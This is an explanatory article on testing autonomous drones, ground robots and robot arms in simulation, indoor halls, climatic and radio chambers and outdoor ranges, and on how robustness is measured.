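# Testing Autonomous Systems Indoors and in the Field: What Each Shows About Robustness

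## The systems and the places where they are tested

An autonomous system is a machine that senses, decides and acts physically without continuous human control. Examples include self-flying drones, driverless ground vehicles and mobile robots. These machines can do well indoors and fail outdoors, or the reverse. Engineers test them both indoors, where they can set the conditions, and outdoors, where they have little control over the weather or the ground.

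In June 2026 Britain opened a 545,000-square-foot drone testing centre, according to the UK government's *Europe's largest drone testing centre opens in Swindon to boost defence innovation*. *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (DefenseScoop, 2026) reports that some of the new drones US soldiers tried out in the Mojave Desert in July overheated, and some lost their radio connection over ridges. People did most of the flying there, so these failures do not necessarily reflect problems with autonomy. Their relevance to autonomy depends on how an autonomous machine works and what each kind of test exposes.

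### The loop inside the machine

An autonomous system repeatedly senses its surroundings, estimates its own state (position, speed, orientation), plans its next action and carries it out. Each action changes what the sensors pick up next. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes much the same cycle in military terms as observe, orient, decide, act.

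A small racing drone illustrates the steps. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the software that a team from Delft University of Technology used to win an autonomous racing competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 and then to beat three human champions in knockout heats. The organisers supplied the 966-gram drone. It flew two laps through eleven square gates in an indoor hall, at up to 100 km/h, with all sensing and computing on board.

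**Sense.** One camera takes 90 pictures a second, and an inertial sensor measures acceleration 1,000 times a second. The drone needs both because at top speed it travels about 31 centimetres between pictures. The environment affects this step directly, because poor light, dirt on the lens, vibration and electrical interference all alter the readings before any software processes them.

**Estimate.** A neural network picks out the gates in each picture, and a further routine finds their corners. The software holds a map of the gates and their sizes, so it can work back from the corners in the picture to the position of the camera. A Kalman filter, the standard method for merging noisy measurements, then combines this with the inertial readings. In simplified form:

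new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − expected measurement)

The prediction comes from adding up recent accelerations. The weight K is larger when the prediction is uncertain and smaller when the measurement is noisy. The environment affects this step through the sensor data and through the assumptions in the map and the model. If someone moves a gate, or a knock tilts the camera by two degrees, the arithmetic still runs correctly but gives a wrong position. The Delft drone's flexible camera mount shifted after impacts and repairs, and the team had to work out the new angle from pictures taken in flight.

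The Delft drone combined planning and control in a single small network, with three layers of 64 units, that turned the estimated state directly into motor commands 500 times a second. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes another entry in the same championship, which kept planning and control in separate modules. Both designs planned from the estimated state, so neither plan could account for anything the estimate left out. The Delft drone could not detect other aircraft, and in a race with four drones in the air at once, it flew into one of them.

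**Act.** Motors turn the commands into thrust. The environment again has a direct effect at this stage, since air density, gusts and the state of the battery all affect where a given command sends the drone. On the fastest lap, the measured forces at times differed from the team's model by more than 30 per cent. The drone stayed stable, which Bahnam and colleagues credit to training the network on simulated drones whose properties varied at random.

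According to the Department of Defense guidebook, only sensing and acting interact with the environment, and the two steps between them are entirely digital. The computer that runs those two steps can still overheat, however. The guidebook also warns that noise, delay or miscalibration in one step can escalate through the rest, as happened to the Delft team. Their accelerometer could register at most 16 g, and hard manoeuvres combined with vibration exceeded that limit and made the readings badly wrong. An error of 2 g lasting a tenth of a second would put the estimated speed off by 2 metres per second. Half a second later, unless the camera corrected it, the estimated position would be off by about a metre, while the gates' openings were 1.5 metres.

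To repair the filter, the team replaced the saturated readings with accelerations computed from a model of the drone, and raised the filter's uncertainty so that it gave the camera more weight. With the controller that won the main event, two of four flights crashed before the repair and none of three after it. Seven flights are too few to quantify the improvement. Better evidence is that the repaired filter, when run on the logs of the failed flights, correctly tracked the drone's path into the gate.

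### Six settings for a test

Engineers can exercise this loop, or parts of it, in settings that run roughly from least to most realistic.

| Setting | Who sets the conditions | What testers measure |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Programmers, entirely, down to the physics | Completion, times and crashes over very many runs |
| Laboratory bench | Engineers, who feed chosen inputs to real components | Computing delay, power use, sensor error |
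| Climatic or radio chamber | Engineers, for one or a few physical factors | Component temperatures and shutdowns; antenna performance and interference |
| Indoor hall | Testers, for layout, lighting and traffic; the building keeps weather out | The whole machine's motion and task success, often against an outside measurement of position |
| Outdoor range | Testers choose site, hour and task; weather, ground and much of the radio background are given | Task success, with a record of the conditions at the time |
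| Deployment | Users and circumstances, and in war an adversary | What users report and onboard logs retain |

Simulation allows more trials than any other setting. The Delft team flew each of its controllers 100 times in simulation, varying the drone's properties by up to 30 per cent, and the average lap times were close to the real ones. The simulations predicted crash rates less well because they did not accurately reproduce errors in camera-based position estimates, which caused some of the real crashes. Other simulations should have the same limitation, since a simulator can produce only the failures whose causes somebody has modelled. The Department of Defense also notes that some autonomy software runs properly only at normal clock speed, so running it in a sped-up simulation makes the test less realistic.

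On a bench, the hardware is real but doesn't move. For example, engineers connect the actual flight computer to simulated sensor signals and check whether its decisions arrive in time. Chambers add physical stress. A climatic chamber heats, chills or humidifies the equipment. The walls of a radio chamber block outside transmissions and absorb reflections, so any interference must come from the equipment itself or from a transmitter the engineers put there. A drone doesn't normally fly its route in either chamber, so the full loop goes untested.

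The hall is where the machine first moves freely and its actions affect what it senses next. Some halls have instruments that record the machine's true position independently of its own estimate, which makes it much easier to find faults and tune software. *On Your Own* (2025) describes a racing drone that outperformed professional pilots in an arena with such instruments and was competitive against a champion in one without them. The opponents differed, so the two results do not show how much the instruments contributed. In Abu Dhabi the organisers banned outside tracking, so the Delft team checked its estimates by predicting where the gates should appear in each picture and measuring the overlap with where they did appear. Halls can also be used for certification, which is part of the centre's work in Swindon, according to Swindon Borough Council's *Swindon cements reputation as UK's autonomous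 systems powerhouse* (2026).

Outdoors, heat, wind, dust and radio conditions act together, and testers don't set their strength. A test range is land, sea or airspace reserved and instrumented for trials, so testers there still control who else is present and what they record. They lose most of that control in deployment. The Mojave exercise fell somewhere between a range test and deployment, because it involved ordinary soldiers and a live opposing force but took place on a reserved training ground. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Scott, who commanded one of the squadrons, told DefenseScoop that "you're going to find things that you didn't know in a testing environment".

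The order in the table is only approximate, because realism depends on the factor in question. A chamber at 50 °C reproduces desert heat better than an outdoor range does on a mild day, but it reproduces every other condition less well. Testers can also combine settings. Live, virtual and constructive testing puts real machines, simulated machines operated by people, and simulated machines run entirely by computer into one exercise. Another method is to run the autonomy software on a stand-in vehicle. The Department of Defense suggests starting with simulated physics, then moving to small, cheap drones and a modified fighter aircraft before putting the software on the intended platform. Testing on a stand-in can reveal software faults early and at low risk, but it cannot show how hot the final machine's electronics will get.

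### Operating conditions

A test result means little without a statement of where the system is meant to work. A system's operating conditions are the environments and tasks that its makers state it is intended for. Engineers, especially those who work on driverless cars, also call these the operational design domain. For the Delft drone, the conditions might be an indoor track with rectangular gates of known size in known places and no other aircraft. The mid-air collision happened outside those conditions and showed a limit of the design, whereas the crashes caused by the saturated accelerometer happened within them and were plain failures.

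The set is hard to write down. The Department of Defense gives the example of a robot arm that must pick up a tool without hitting anything. "The arm shall not contact objects" contradicts "the arm shall grasp the tool". Listing the objects to avoid does not fix the rule, since no list includes everything that may turn up in the workspace. Vaguer wording leaves the designer and the tester with nothing to check. According to the guidebook, the difficulty arises because people want autonomous machines for uncertain environments, whose details nobody can fully know when writing the requirements. Narrow operating conditions are easier to test, but they may leave out much of what users will encounter.

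### Developmental and operational tests

Tests also differ in purpose. Engineers run developmental tests while building a system, to find faults and check the design. Operational tests come later, with typical users and realistic conditions, to determine whether the system is fit for use. The Defense Science Board's *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) matches developmental testing with what systems engineers call verification (does the system meet its requirements?) and operational testing with validation (does it perform as intended?). A system can pass developmental tests and fail operational ones if its requirements left something out.

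US law makes this distinction for the armed forces. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* defines operational testing as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" that determines whether equipment is effective and suitable for "typical military users". The official in charge of operational testing may advise on developmental testing but cannot be responsible for it, and works independently of the officials who buy the equipment. These rules keep people with a stake in the design from making the final judgement.

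Developmental tests can take place outdoors as well as indoors, and engineers often take a half-finished machine to an outdoor range to see what breaks. The work is developmental because they may change the machine as they go, as the Delft team did when it trained several controllers during the competition and picked the fastest for the races against people. In an operational test, such changes would undermine the result, because nobody could say which version had passed.

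Software updates make this arrangement harder to maintain, because an autonomous system may receive them weekly or even daily, and a test result strictly applies only to the version that flew. Both the Defense Science Board and the Department of Defense therefore want testing to continue throughout a system's life instead of ending before fielding. The guidebook acknowledges a tradeoff between the speed and quality of this testing.

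### Degrees of autonomy

A person steers a remotely piloted machine throughout, usually over a radio link. A partly automated machine handles some functions itself, such as holding its position or flying home after losing the link, and leaves the rest to a person. An autonomous machine runs the whole control loop itself for some period. The Department of Defense instead classifies machines by the human's role. A person is "in the loop" if they must approve the machine's decisions, "on the loop" if they watch and can step in, and "out of the loop" if they do neither. A machine can move between these categories in a single trip. For example, a driverless truck might handle clear roads alone, then stop at roadworks and call for a remote operator.

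Weapons policy defines autonomy differently. Under US rules, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A drone can fly itself for an hour and still count as a semi-autonomous weapon if a person chose the target.

Most of the drones in the Mojave were largely piloted. Soldiers flew them by video, though some models could track a target automatically or return if they lost contact, and one set of three had software that let a single operator fly them all. The exercise therefore provides little evidence about how well software perceives or plans in a desert, but a good deal about hardware. Autonomous drones use the same kinds of batteries, motors, cameras and processors, and often carry more computing power, which produces more heat.

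How much carries over from piloted to autonomous drones depends on the failure. An overheated processor can ground either. A lost radio link can end a piloted flight, but an autonomous drone may continue if it does not need the link for navigation or for permission to act. A pilot's clumsy landing has no direct counterpart in an autonomous drone, though the software will have errors of its own.

Hardware faults can be worse for an autonomous machine because no pilot is there to notice them. In Abu Dhabi the drone's long camera cables bent under hard thrust and picked up interference from other electronics. Over ten recorded flights this corrupted between 8 and 75 per cent of the pictures, and two flights ended in crashes. A human pilot would have seen the picture break up and could have slowed down, but the Delft software had to detect the damage itself. It discarded gate corners that did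 not fit the predicted position, and the drone completed the track with half the pictures corrupted. In the worst case the drone flew more than 25 metres without a valid picture, passed through one gate and hit the next. The team's most reliable controller finished 38 of its 43 flights, and Bahnam and colleagues attribute most of the mishaps to hardware or development work.

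## What robustness means and how it is measured

Robustness is how well a system keeps doing its task as conditions vary over a stated set. For example, the Delft team's most reliable controller finished 38 of its 43 flights on an indoor track, and its robustness to dimmer light or moving air is how well it would have flown in those conditions. The engineering association IEEE used a similar definition in its 1990 software glossary. *Robustness Inside Out Testing*, by Katz, Zizyte and colleagues, quotes it as the degree to which a system "can function correctly in the presence of invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions".

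To quantify robustness, testers fix a task and write p(e) for the chance that the system completes it in environment e. The environment includes everything outside the machine that matters to the task, such as wind speed, temperature and light. Testers use a probability because two flights in the same average wind meet different gusts. They estimate p(e) by repeating the task, and more repeats give a more precise estimate.

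The number also depends on what counts as success. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Evaluation Suite for Robust Adaptive Quadcopter Control*, count a simulated flight as failed if the drone is ever more than 5 metres from its intended position. All three controllers they tested (the software that steers the drone along its path) kept a success rate of 100 per cent in gusts of up to 5 metres per second, although their position errors grew with the wind. A drone inspecting a bridge from two metres away would need a stricter limit, which the same controllers might not have met.

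### Average, worst case and curve

There are three common ways to summarise p(e):

- **Average:** w₁p(e₁) + w₂p(e₂) + …, where each weight w is the share of use that takes place in that environment, and the weights add up to 1.
- **Worst case:** the smallest p(e) in the stated set of environments.
- **Curve:** p plotted against one rising stress, such as wind speed, with other conditions held fixed.

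Suppose drone A succeeds 90 per cent of the time in each of four conditions: calm air, rain, dusk and strong wind. Drone B always succeeds in the first three but succeeds only 60 per cent of the time in strong wind. If the four conditions are weighted equally, B's average is (100 + 100 + 100 + 60) / 4 = 90 per cent, the same as A's, but its worst case is 60 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for A.

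The tie depends on the weights. If a fraction w of flights meets strong wind, B's average is 100 − 40w per cent. This is higher than A's average if fewer than a quarter of flights meet strong wind, and lower if more do. An average therefore means little without its weights, though testers can sometimes reweight old results for a new mix of conditions.

Measuring robustness by the worst case requires no weights, but the worst case is hard to find. Katz and colleagues looked for faults in the software of a wheeled robot, the Clearpath Husky. Its navigation program crashed when given valid destinations in one narrow strip of the map. By their estimate, random testing would have needed about 60,000 tests for a 90 per cent chance of hitting the strip, which implies that the strip held roughly one input in 26,000. A fault that rare hardly affects the average, but it makes the worst case zero. Katz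 and colleagues found it by first making the navigation program fail in isolation and then searching for outside inputs that would cause the same failure. They had slightly modified the robot's code for the demonstration, and outside inputs could not trigger the crash in the original code.

A curve gives more detail than either single number because it shows how much stress the system tolerates and whether performance falls gradually or suddenly. Testers often summarise the curve by one point, such as the wind speed at which half the flights crash.

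### Graded tests of drones and robot arms

Earlier graded tests in image recognition added defects such as blur and noise to photographs. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) recounts that those benchmarks showed that small changes in an image can expose brittle visual features. They tested only perception, whereas newer benchmarks test the whole loop from perception to action.

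In *Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control*, Huang (2026) simulated 7,290 flights of a 0.83-kilogram racing drone hovering in winds from 0 to 12 metres per second. The study compared two conventional controllers with neural-network controllers trained by trial and error. In calm air, a conventional PID controller, the most common type in industry, was as accurate as the learned controllers and never crashed. At 8 metres per second it crashed every time, while the learned controllers crashed in at most 14 per cent of flights.

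The PID controller's settings came from a 27-gram drone, and Huang deliberately left them unchanged, so this result is not evidence against PID control in general. The other conventional controller, which Huang tuned on the racing drone in calm air, did not crash at any wind speed. A test in calm air alone would not have shown the difference between good and bad settings.

The curve also depends on the airframe. On the 27-gram drone, half the flights crashed in winds of 7.4 to 8.9 metres per second with the learned controllers, and 6.5 with a PID controller tuned for that drone. Huang calculates that a wind of 8 metres per second accelerates the small drone by about 8 metres per second squared, nearly as much as gravity, and the racing drone by only 0.5. All of this comes from simulation, so the exact crash points may differ for real drones.

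*GustPilot* (Habel, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in real flights. A 50-gram drone flew itself through gates in a hall, using the same type of learned planner with each of two controllers. In still air, it completed all ten flights with one controller and nine of ten with the other. With four fans blowing across the route, it again completed all ten with the first controller but none with the second. Cameras in the hall supplied the drone's position and an external computer ran the planner, so these flights tested control in wind but not onboard sensing.

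*LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests robot arms in simulation by disturbing the robot's hardware and setup while keeping the tasks the same. It covers eight neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The eleven kinds of disturbance include a shifted camera, worn gripper pads and a control loop running at the wrong rate. Each has five levels of severity, with 500 trials per condition. Across the eight networks, the success rate fell from 93 per cent without disturbance to 91, 85, 77, 59 and 51 per cent as severity rose.

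Two of these models resemble drones A and B in the example. Cosmos Policy had an average success rate of 81 per cent over all the disturbances, and OFT-Plus had 80 per cent. But Cosmos Policy's success fell to 42 per cent when the control loop ran at the wrong rate, while OFT-Plus never fell below 61 per cent on any kind of disturbance.

Cui and colleagues applied one disturbance at a time. Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, checked whether such results predict what happens when disturbances combine. They ran six models from 400 starting set-ups, first with each of six disturbances alone and then with all six together. In the most affected condition, 34.5 per cent of set-ups gave mismatched results, meaning that the model either passed all six separate tests but failed the combined one, or failed at least one separate test but passed the combined one. Chance may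 explain some of these mismatches, since some of the models choose their movements partly at random. Even so, testers cannot safely infer p(e) for a hot and windy day from separate tests in heat and in wind.

### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the mix of conditions in testing or training and the mix in use. *A Comprehensive Survey on Physical Risk Control* (2025) describes it for learned models as a gap between two probability distributions, P_train for the training data and P_test for the data the model receives later. Training adjusts the model until its outputs are right on examples from P_train, but does little to constrain its outputs on inputs unlike those examples. The model may also have learned a spurious correlation, meaning a feature that happened to accompany the right answer in training. An obstacle detector trained only in sunshine, for example,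 might come to rely on shadows, which disappear under cloud.

Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, measured how quickly a learned detector that looks for drones in ground-camera pictures can fail as fog thickens. They trained one version of the detector on clear pictures and another on a mix of clear and foggy ones, and added ten densities of artificial fog to the same test pictures. The study concerns perception alone. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and combine missed drones, false alarms and how tightly the detector's boxes fit.

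| Fog density (scattering coefficient) | Trained on clear pictures | Trained on clear and foggy pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.567 | 0.515 |
| 0.05 | 0.373 | 0.496 |
| 0.07 | 0.188 | 0.463 |
| 0.09 | 0.088 | 0.408 |
| 0.11 | 0.047 | 0.314 |
| 0.14 | 0.022 | 0.093 |

At a fog density of 0.09, the detector trained on clear-air data scored 0.088. If testers had tried only clear air and the thickest fog and drawn a straight line between the two scores, they would have expected about 0.22.

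The drop is sudden partly because the detector reports a drone only when its confidence exceeds a threshold. Fog reduces the contrast between drone and sky, which lowers confidence, and many detections fall below the threshold at similar fog densities. At a density of 0.07, the clear-trained detector found 38 per cent of the drones, down from 92 per cent in clear air. The boxes it did draw were about as accurate as in clear air. When the detector misses a drone, it gives the same output as it would for an empty sky, so software that relied on it would get no warning.

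The curve for real fog may be less steep, because the artificial fog was thickest in the middle of the picture, where most of the drones were. When Levy Birkental and colleagues spread the fog evenly, the detector trained on clear images scored 0.492 in the lightest fog and 0.114 in the thickest.

Training on foggy pictures delayed the collapse but lowered the score in clear air by about 9 per cent. Training for one kind of shift also may not help with another. Cui and colleagues tested OFT-Plus, a version of another model with extra training on altered scenes and images. The extra training raised success with a moved camera from 59 to 79 per cent, but made almost no difference when the arm's movements were misaligned with the camera's view.

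With a learned controller, a small error can also put the machine in a position that the training examples did not include, where the next error may be larger.

Some shifts do no harm, however. One of Huang's learned controllers, trained without wind, crashed in 6 per cent of calm flights and 10 per cent of flights in the most realistic simulated wind, a difference too small to mean much with 50 flights in each condition. The wind hardly disturbed the racing drone because it had more power than it needed. *Early Warning Signals* notes that an unusual input may be harmless and that a failure may closely follow a familiar one. An alarm for unfamiliar inputs can therefore go off when nothing is wrong and miss some failures.

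Conventional controllers can also fail abruptly. Zhang and colleagues tested one that could follow a circle when its commands arrived 0.06 seconds late but became unstable at 0.07 seconds. But with learned models, engineers often cannot tell where the limit lies by inspecting the model. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that the performance of such "black box" components is unknown in untested scenarios.

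### Reliability, peak performance, resilience and safety

People often use these four words interchangeably with robustness, but each names a property that can vary independently of robustness. The guidebook's glossary does not define robustness, reliability or resilience.

**Reliability** is how consistently a system works over repeated use in given conditions. Huang's badly tuned PID controller was reliable in calm air, with no crashes in 50 flights, but it was not robust to wind. Drone A in the example above is robust but not reliable. Its success rate is the same in all conditions, but it fails on one flight in ten, which would be far too many for a drone carrying medical samples.

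**Peak performance** is the best a system does in favourable conditions. Of the eight models Cui and colleagues tested, X-VLA had the highest success rate without disturbances, at 97.6 per cent, but ranked sixth when they averaged over the disturbances, at 71 per cent. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) similarly reports that the model with the best robustness average ranked below several others on undisturbed tasks.

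**Resilience** is the ability to recover after a disturbance has already done some harm. If a gust blows a drone six metres off course and it returns to finish the route, it has shown resilience, but the flight still counts as a failure under Zhang and colleagues' 5-metre rule. A heavier drone that gusts barely move would pass, even if it could never right itself after being tipped over. To test recovery, experimenters have to change the conditions partway through a task. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) treats such changes separately from those present at the start. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) compares attempts that share the same history up to the change, so that any difference in success comes from what happens afterwards.

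**Safety** is freedom from unacceptable harm to people and property. A robot arm that reliably delivers a cup but knocks over a kettle on the way is robust at its task and still unsafe. *RoboPRO* (2026) notes that many benchmarks use nearly empty tables, where such collisions cannot happen. It adds clutter and counts hazardous contacts.

### Safe failure and mission failure

A machine can also fail at its task and remain safe. In the Mojave exercise, heat close to 43 °C forced down a drone that should have kept circling, according to 凤凰网's *奔向AI战争的美军，掉线了？* (2026), a Chinese summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. A sergeant was operating the drone, so it may not have landed autonomously.

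Suppose an autonomous drone must circle a valley for 30 minutes but lands itself whenever it gets too hot. If it always has to land early at 43 °C, p(e) at that temperature is zero. That score is correct for the mission, since the drone is not robust to heat. But a drone that burns out and falls onto a road also scores zero, so p(e) alone does not distinguish a safe landing from a crash.

Testers therefore need a second function, q(e), for the chance that a flight ends without harm, whether or not the drone completes its task. Suppose two drones each make 100 flights in the heat. The first completes its task in 40 and lands safely in the other 60, so p is 40 per cent and q is 100 per cent. The second completes its task in 70 and crashes, causing damage, in the other 30, so p and q are both 70 per cent. Most people would choose the first drone for flights over a town, but some would choose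 the second for an urgent search over empty desert.

The safe landings should not count as successes, because the first drone would then score 100 per cent in heat that stops most of its missions, and so would a drone that never took off. Testers can avoid this by fixing the task before the trial and recording completed missions, safe stops and harmful failures separately.

Whether a landing is safe also depends on the environment. A landing that may harm nobody on empty sand could kill someone on a motorway. The drone also needs a working processor and enough battery to land, so it has to start descending before the heat disables either.

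## What a controlled indoor test can show

When a drone crashes on a hot, windy afternoon, the cause may be the heat, the wind, a worn battery or the software. Indoors, engineers can change one of these and hold the others constant. They can also repeat the trial, measure the drone's actual position, and let it crash at little cost.

### One factor at a time

Internal validity is how far a test supports the claim that a given factor caused the result. It is separate from external validity, which is how far the result holds outside the conditions of the test. To claim that wind lowers a drone's success rate, testers need to know this difference:

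effect of wind = p(wind) − p(still air), with everything else the same

If the windy flights also took place at dusk, the difference includes the effect of poor light.

The fan test by Habel and colleagues, in which one controller's completed flights fell from nine in ten to none, comes close to the ideal because the hall and the gates stayed the same. The repeated flights also make luck an unlikely explanation. If the fans had made no difference and the nine completed flights had fallen at random among the twenty, all nine would have been in still air in only 10 of 167,960 possible arrangements, or about one in 17,000. The Delft team's flights before and after the repair of its filter are much weaker evidence, because chance alone would put both crashes before the repair 29 per cent of the time.

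Repeating a test does not isolate a factor's effect if something else changes along with that factor. If testers make all their still-air flights in the morning and all their windy flights in the afternoon, and a camera mount slips at noon, the resulting errors will look like an effect of wind. Testers can avoid this indoors by using fans to alternate the conditions or randomize their order, which they cannot do with the weather outdoors.

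For robots that work on open ground, Norris and Patterson (2019), in *System-Level Testing and Evaluation Plan for Field Robots*, recommend starting with a clear path and adding harder obstacles until the robot fails or reaches the intended limit. Testers then repeat the series with harder missions, and after that on rougher terrain. Because each step changes little, testers can check the latest change first when the robot fails. The early steps can still miss failures that occur only when certain conditions combine, like those Sawada and Kasahara found.

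### Motion-capture halls and wind walls

A motion-capture hall has cameras around its walls that track reflective markers on the machine. Each camera gives the direction to a marker, and software combines the directions from several cameras into a position, often accurate to about a millimetre. With this independent measurement, engineers can split the machine's error into two parts:

true − intended = (true − estimated) + (estimated − intended)

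When a machine misses its target position, part of the miss comes from error in its estimate of where it is, and the rest comes from error in its steering. Suppose a drone passes 40 centimetres to the right of a gate's centre, but estimates that it is only 5 centimetres to the right and logs a nearly perfect pass. Estimation error accounts for 35 centimetres of the miss, so engineers should check the camera and the filter before changing the controller.

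The hall's cameras can also send the drone its position, as they did in the fan test. This almost removes the estimation error. A drone that flies well on supplied positions is less autonomous than one that works out its own, even if the two flights look identical on video.

A wind wall is an array of fans that blows air across the flying space. The one at the California Institute of Technology has more than 1,200 small computer-controlled fans. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, used it to fly a drone in winds of up to 12.1 metres per second. Engineers can replay the same sequence of gusts for each controller they compare. However, the wall is only about three metres wide, so it cannot produce a gust as broad as a street.

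Crashes are less serious in a hall with nets, spare propellers and no bystanders. Testers need many crashes because, to find the wind speed at which half the flights fail, they have to fly the drone in winds well above the speed at which it starts to fail.

### Climatic and radio chambers

During the Second World War, the US Army Air Forces tested aircraft for cold weather at Ladd Field in Alaska. The work was expensive and produced few results, according to the National Park Service's *McKinley Climatic Laboratory*. Lieutenant Colonel Ashley McKinley argued that a refrigerated hangar would give better results and cost as little as a tenth as much. The military built one at Eglin Field in Florida and ran the first tests there in 1947. The hangar's main chamber is about 77 metres wide, 61 metres deep and 21 metres high at the centre.

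The McKinley Climatic Laboratory can now produce any temperature from −54 to 74 °C. Velasco's *McKinley Climatic Laboratory home to world’s largest climatic chamber* also lists artificial sunlight, humidity, rain, snow, ice, sand, dust and salt fog. A separate system supplies conditioned air so that engines can run at full power indoors. According to the trade site Airforce Technology, the laboratory can produce rain at 380 millimetres an hour and wind at 60 knots (31 metres per second), but not lightning or tornadoes.

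Velasco writes that testing there has proved much cheaper than testing in the real world. But Velasco works at the laboratory, and the earlier estimate came from the man who proposed the laboratory, so neither source is independent. It is easier to accept that indoor testing gives engineers more control. A team in Alaska has to wait for a day at −50 °C and may never get another like it, whereas a chamber can hold that temperature while engineers change a battery and try again.

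Engineers can test aircraft in the hangar in any operating condition "except flying", according to Invention & Technology's *McKinley Climatic Laboratory*. They could run a drone's motors and processor at a fixed workload and record the temperature at which something shuts down, which would establish a limit for the hardware under that workload. A drone that passed could still fail in the desert, where sunlight, airflow and workload may combine differently.

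Radio-absorbing chambers, also called anechoic chambers, let testers control radio conditions, much as climatic chambers let them control weather. Barton, in *New ‘silent hangar’ to test UK systems against electronic warfare*, reports that Britain's Ministry of Defence gave the company QinetiQ a £20 million contract to build one at Boscombe Down in Wiltshire. It is designed to hold an armoured vehicle or a Protector, a large military drone, and to test how well such machines withstand jamming, in which someone deliberately transmits signals to drown out the wanted ones.

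In a shielded chamber with absorbent walls, engineers can raise a jammer's power in steps and record the level at which the machine loses its navigation or its link. They can repeat the test at the same power without disturbing aircraft or telephones outside. Because the walls absorb the signal, the test leaves out the reflections that hills and buildings would produce outdoors, so the measured level applies to a jammer with a direct line to the machine.

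### Standard test lanes

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) leads the development of more than 50 standard tests for robots that emergency crews and soldiers use. According to NIST's *Ground Robot Tests*, each test has an apparatus that other sites can copy, a script for the operator, a quantity to measure and a definition of a fault. Buyers can therefore compare robots that different laboratories tested in different years.

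One test measures how fast a robot can travel without losing accuracy. The robot drives along a 24-metre line, keeping the line between its wheels or tracks, then goes around an obstacle and returns. NIST's *Maneuvering and Mobility Tests* (2021) counts a fault if the line shows beside the robot, if anyone touches the robot or helps the operator, or if the robot disturbs the apparatus in a way that would change the next run. Testers can run the test in bright light, at 300 lux or more, or in near darkness, below 1 lux. Other lanes have sand, gravel, ramps, uneven blocks, or stairs with debris. Drone lanes can also go indoors, and the smallest fits on a basketball court, according to NIST's *Introduction to Ground Robot Test Methods* (2022).

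The usual aim is to show 80 per cent reliability with 80 per cent confidence. A robot meets it by completing 10 repetitions with no faults, 20 with at most one, or 30 with at most three. A robot whose true success rate is 80 per cent has about an 11 per cent chance (0.8¹⁰) of completing 10 repetitions without a fault. If it has a fault, testers may extend the trial to 20 repetitions and then to 30, which raises its total chance of passing to about 19.5 per cent. That is just within the 20 per cent that the stated confidence allows, and a less reliable robot would pass less often.

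This is a modest standard. To show 99 per cent reliability with the same confidence, a robot would need to complete 161 runs without a fault. The calculation assumes that runs are independent and conditions stay the same, so the result applies only to the lane and lighting used in the test. NIST tests environmental factors such as lighting and wetness individually, not in combination.

Two other rules help prevent comparisons that make a robot look better than it is. Testers keep the robot's configuration the same for the whole set of tests, according to ASTM International's *Standard Test Methods For Response Robots*, so a maker cannot fit large tracks for the stairs and then remove them for a narrow passage. The operator also works where they cannot see or hear the robot, as in a real emergency.

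Most of these tests are for robots that people drive. ASTM International's *Standard Test Method for Evaluating Response Robot Mobility* (2025), the latest revision of the gravel test, is still intended for remotely operated machines. A score therefore reflects both the robot and its operator. Engineers can send an autonomous robot down the same lane, but they should be careful because NIST wants developers to know the tests in advance and practise them. A developer who trains a controller on copies of the lane may get a high score with a robot that cannot handle a different staircase.

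### The Swindon centre

The Swindon testing centre, officially called the Uncrewed Systems Centre, is in a building named DroneTEX. It covers about 50,600 square metres, or 19 times the area of the Abu Dhabi racecourse, though some of the floor may not be flying space. The UK government describes it as the country's focal point for developing and testing drones, and wants it to help bring new equipment into service in weeks instead of years. According to *MOD indoor uncrewed testing facility confirmed for Swindon* (Hudson, 2026), the Ministry of Defence also wants the centre to put new technology under pressure in a safe environment and to support exports by certifying products.

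The trade publication Logistics Matters reports that companies will be able to test there all year without restrictions from weather or airspace. Airspace is an obstacle for drone makers. Scott McClelland, whose company chose a site in Swindon, told a UK Parliament committee about "real challenges" in finding airspace for operational testing.

Much less is known about the conditions the centre can create. The government's announcement does not give the height of the flying space or mention wind, temperature, jamming or position-tracking equipment. It also leaves out what a drone must do to earn a certificate and how much of the testing will involve drones that fly themselves. Until the ministry publishes these details, outsiders cannot judge what a pass at Swindon implies about robustness.

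It is also unclear how much equipment was in place when the centre opened on 12 June 2026. That morning, Swindon 24's *MOD commits to Swindon’s future with Europe’s largest drone testing centre* (2026) captioned a photograph of the site as the building "that will become" the centre. The government's target had been February, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Uncrewed Systems* (2026). In the same answer, the minister withheld the numbers and types of British military drones on security grounds, so some details of the centre may also stay secret.

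### Indoor drone racing

Racing strains the whole control loop while the organisers hold most of the surroundings fixed. *Champion-level Drone Racing Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a University of Zurich system that in 2022 became the first autonomous drone to beat champion pilots in head-to-head races. Swift won 15 of 25 races against three champions and set the fastest time.

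According to Bahnam and colleagues, Swift reached about 22 metres per second (79 km/h) on an indoor track. Its neural network commanded total thrust and rotation rates, as a human pilot does. Kaufmann and colleagues warned that its vision system could fail if the surroundings looked different from those in training.

The next major contest was the 2025 championship in Abu Dhabi that the Delft team won. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* describes the format. The drones flew in an area of 95 by 28 metres. There were four kinds of race, which tested different abilities:

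- **Time trial:** one drone flew two laps of a 170-metre track, as a test of the whole system.
- **Drag race:** a straight course tested top speed and stability, with little demand for turning.
- **Four-drone race:** the drones had to avoid one another as well as follow the track.
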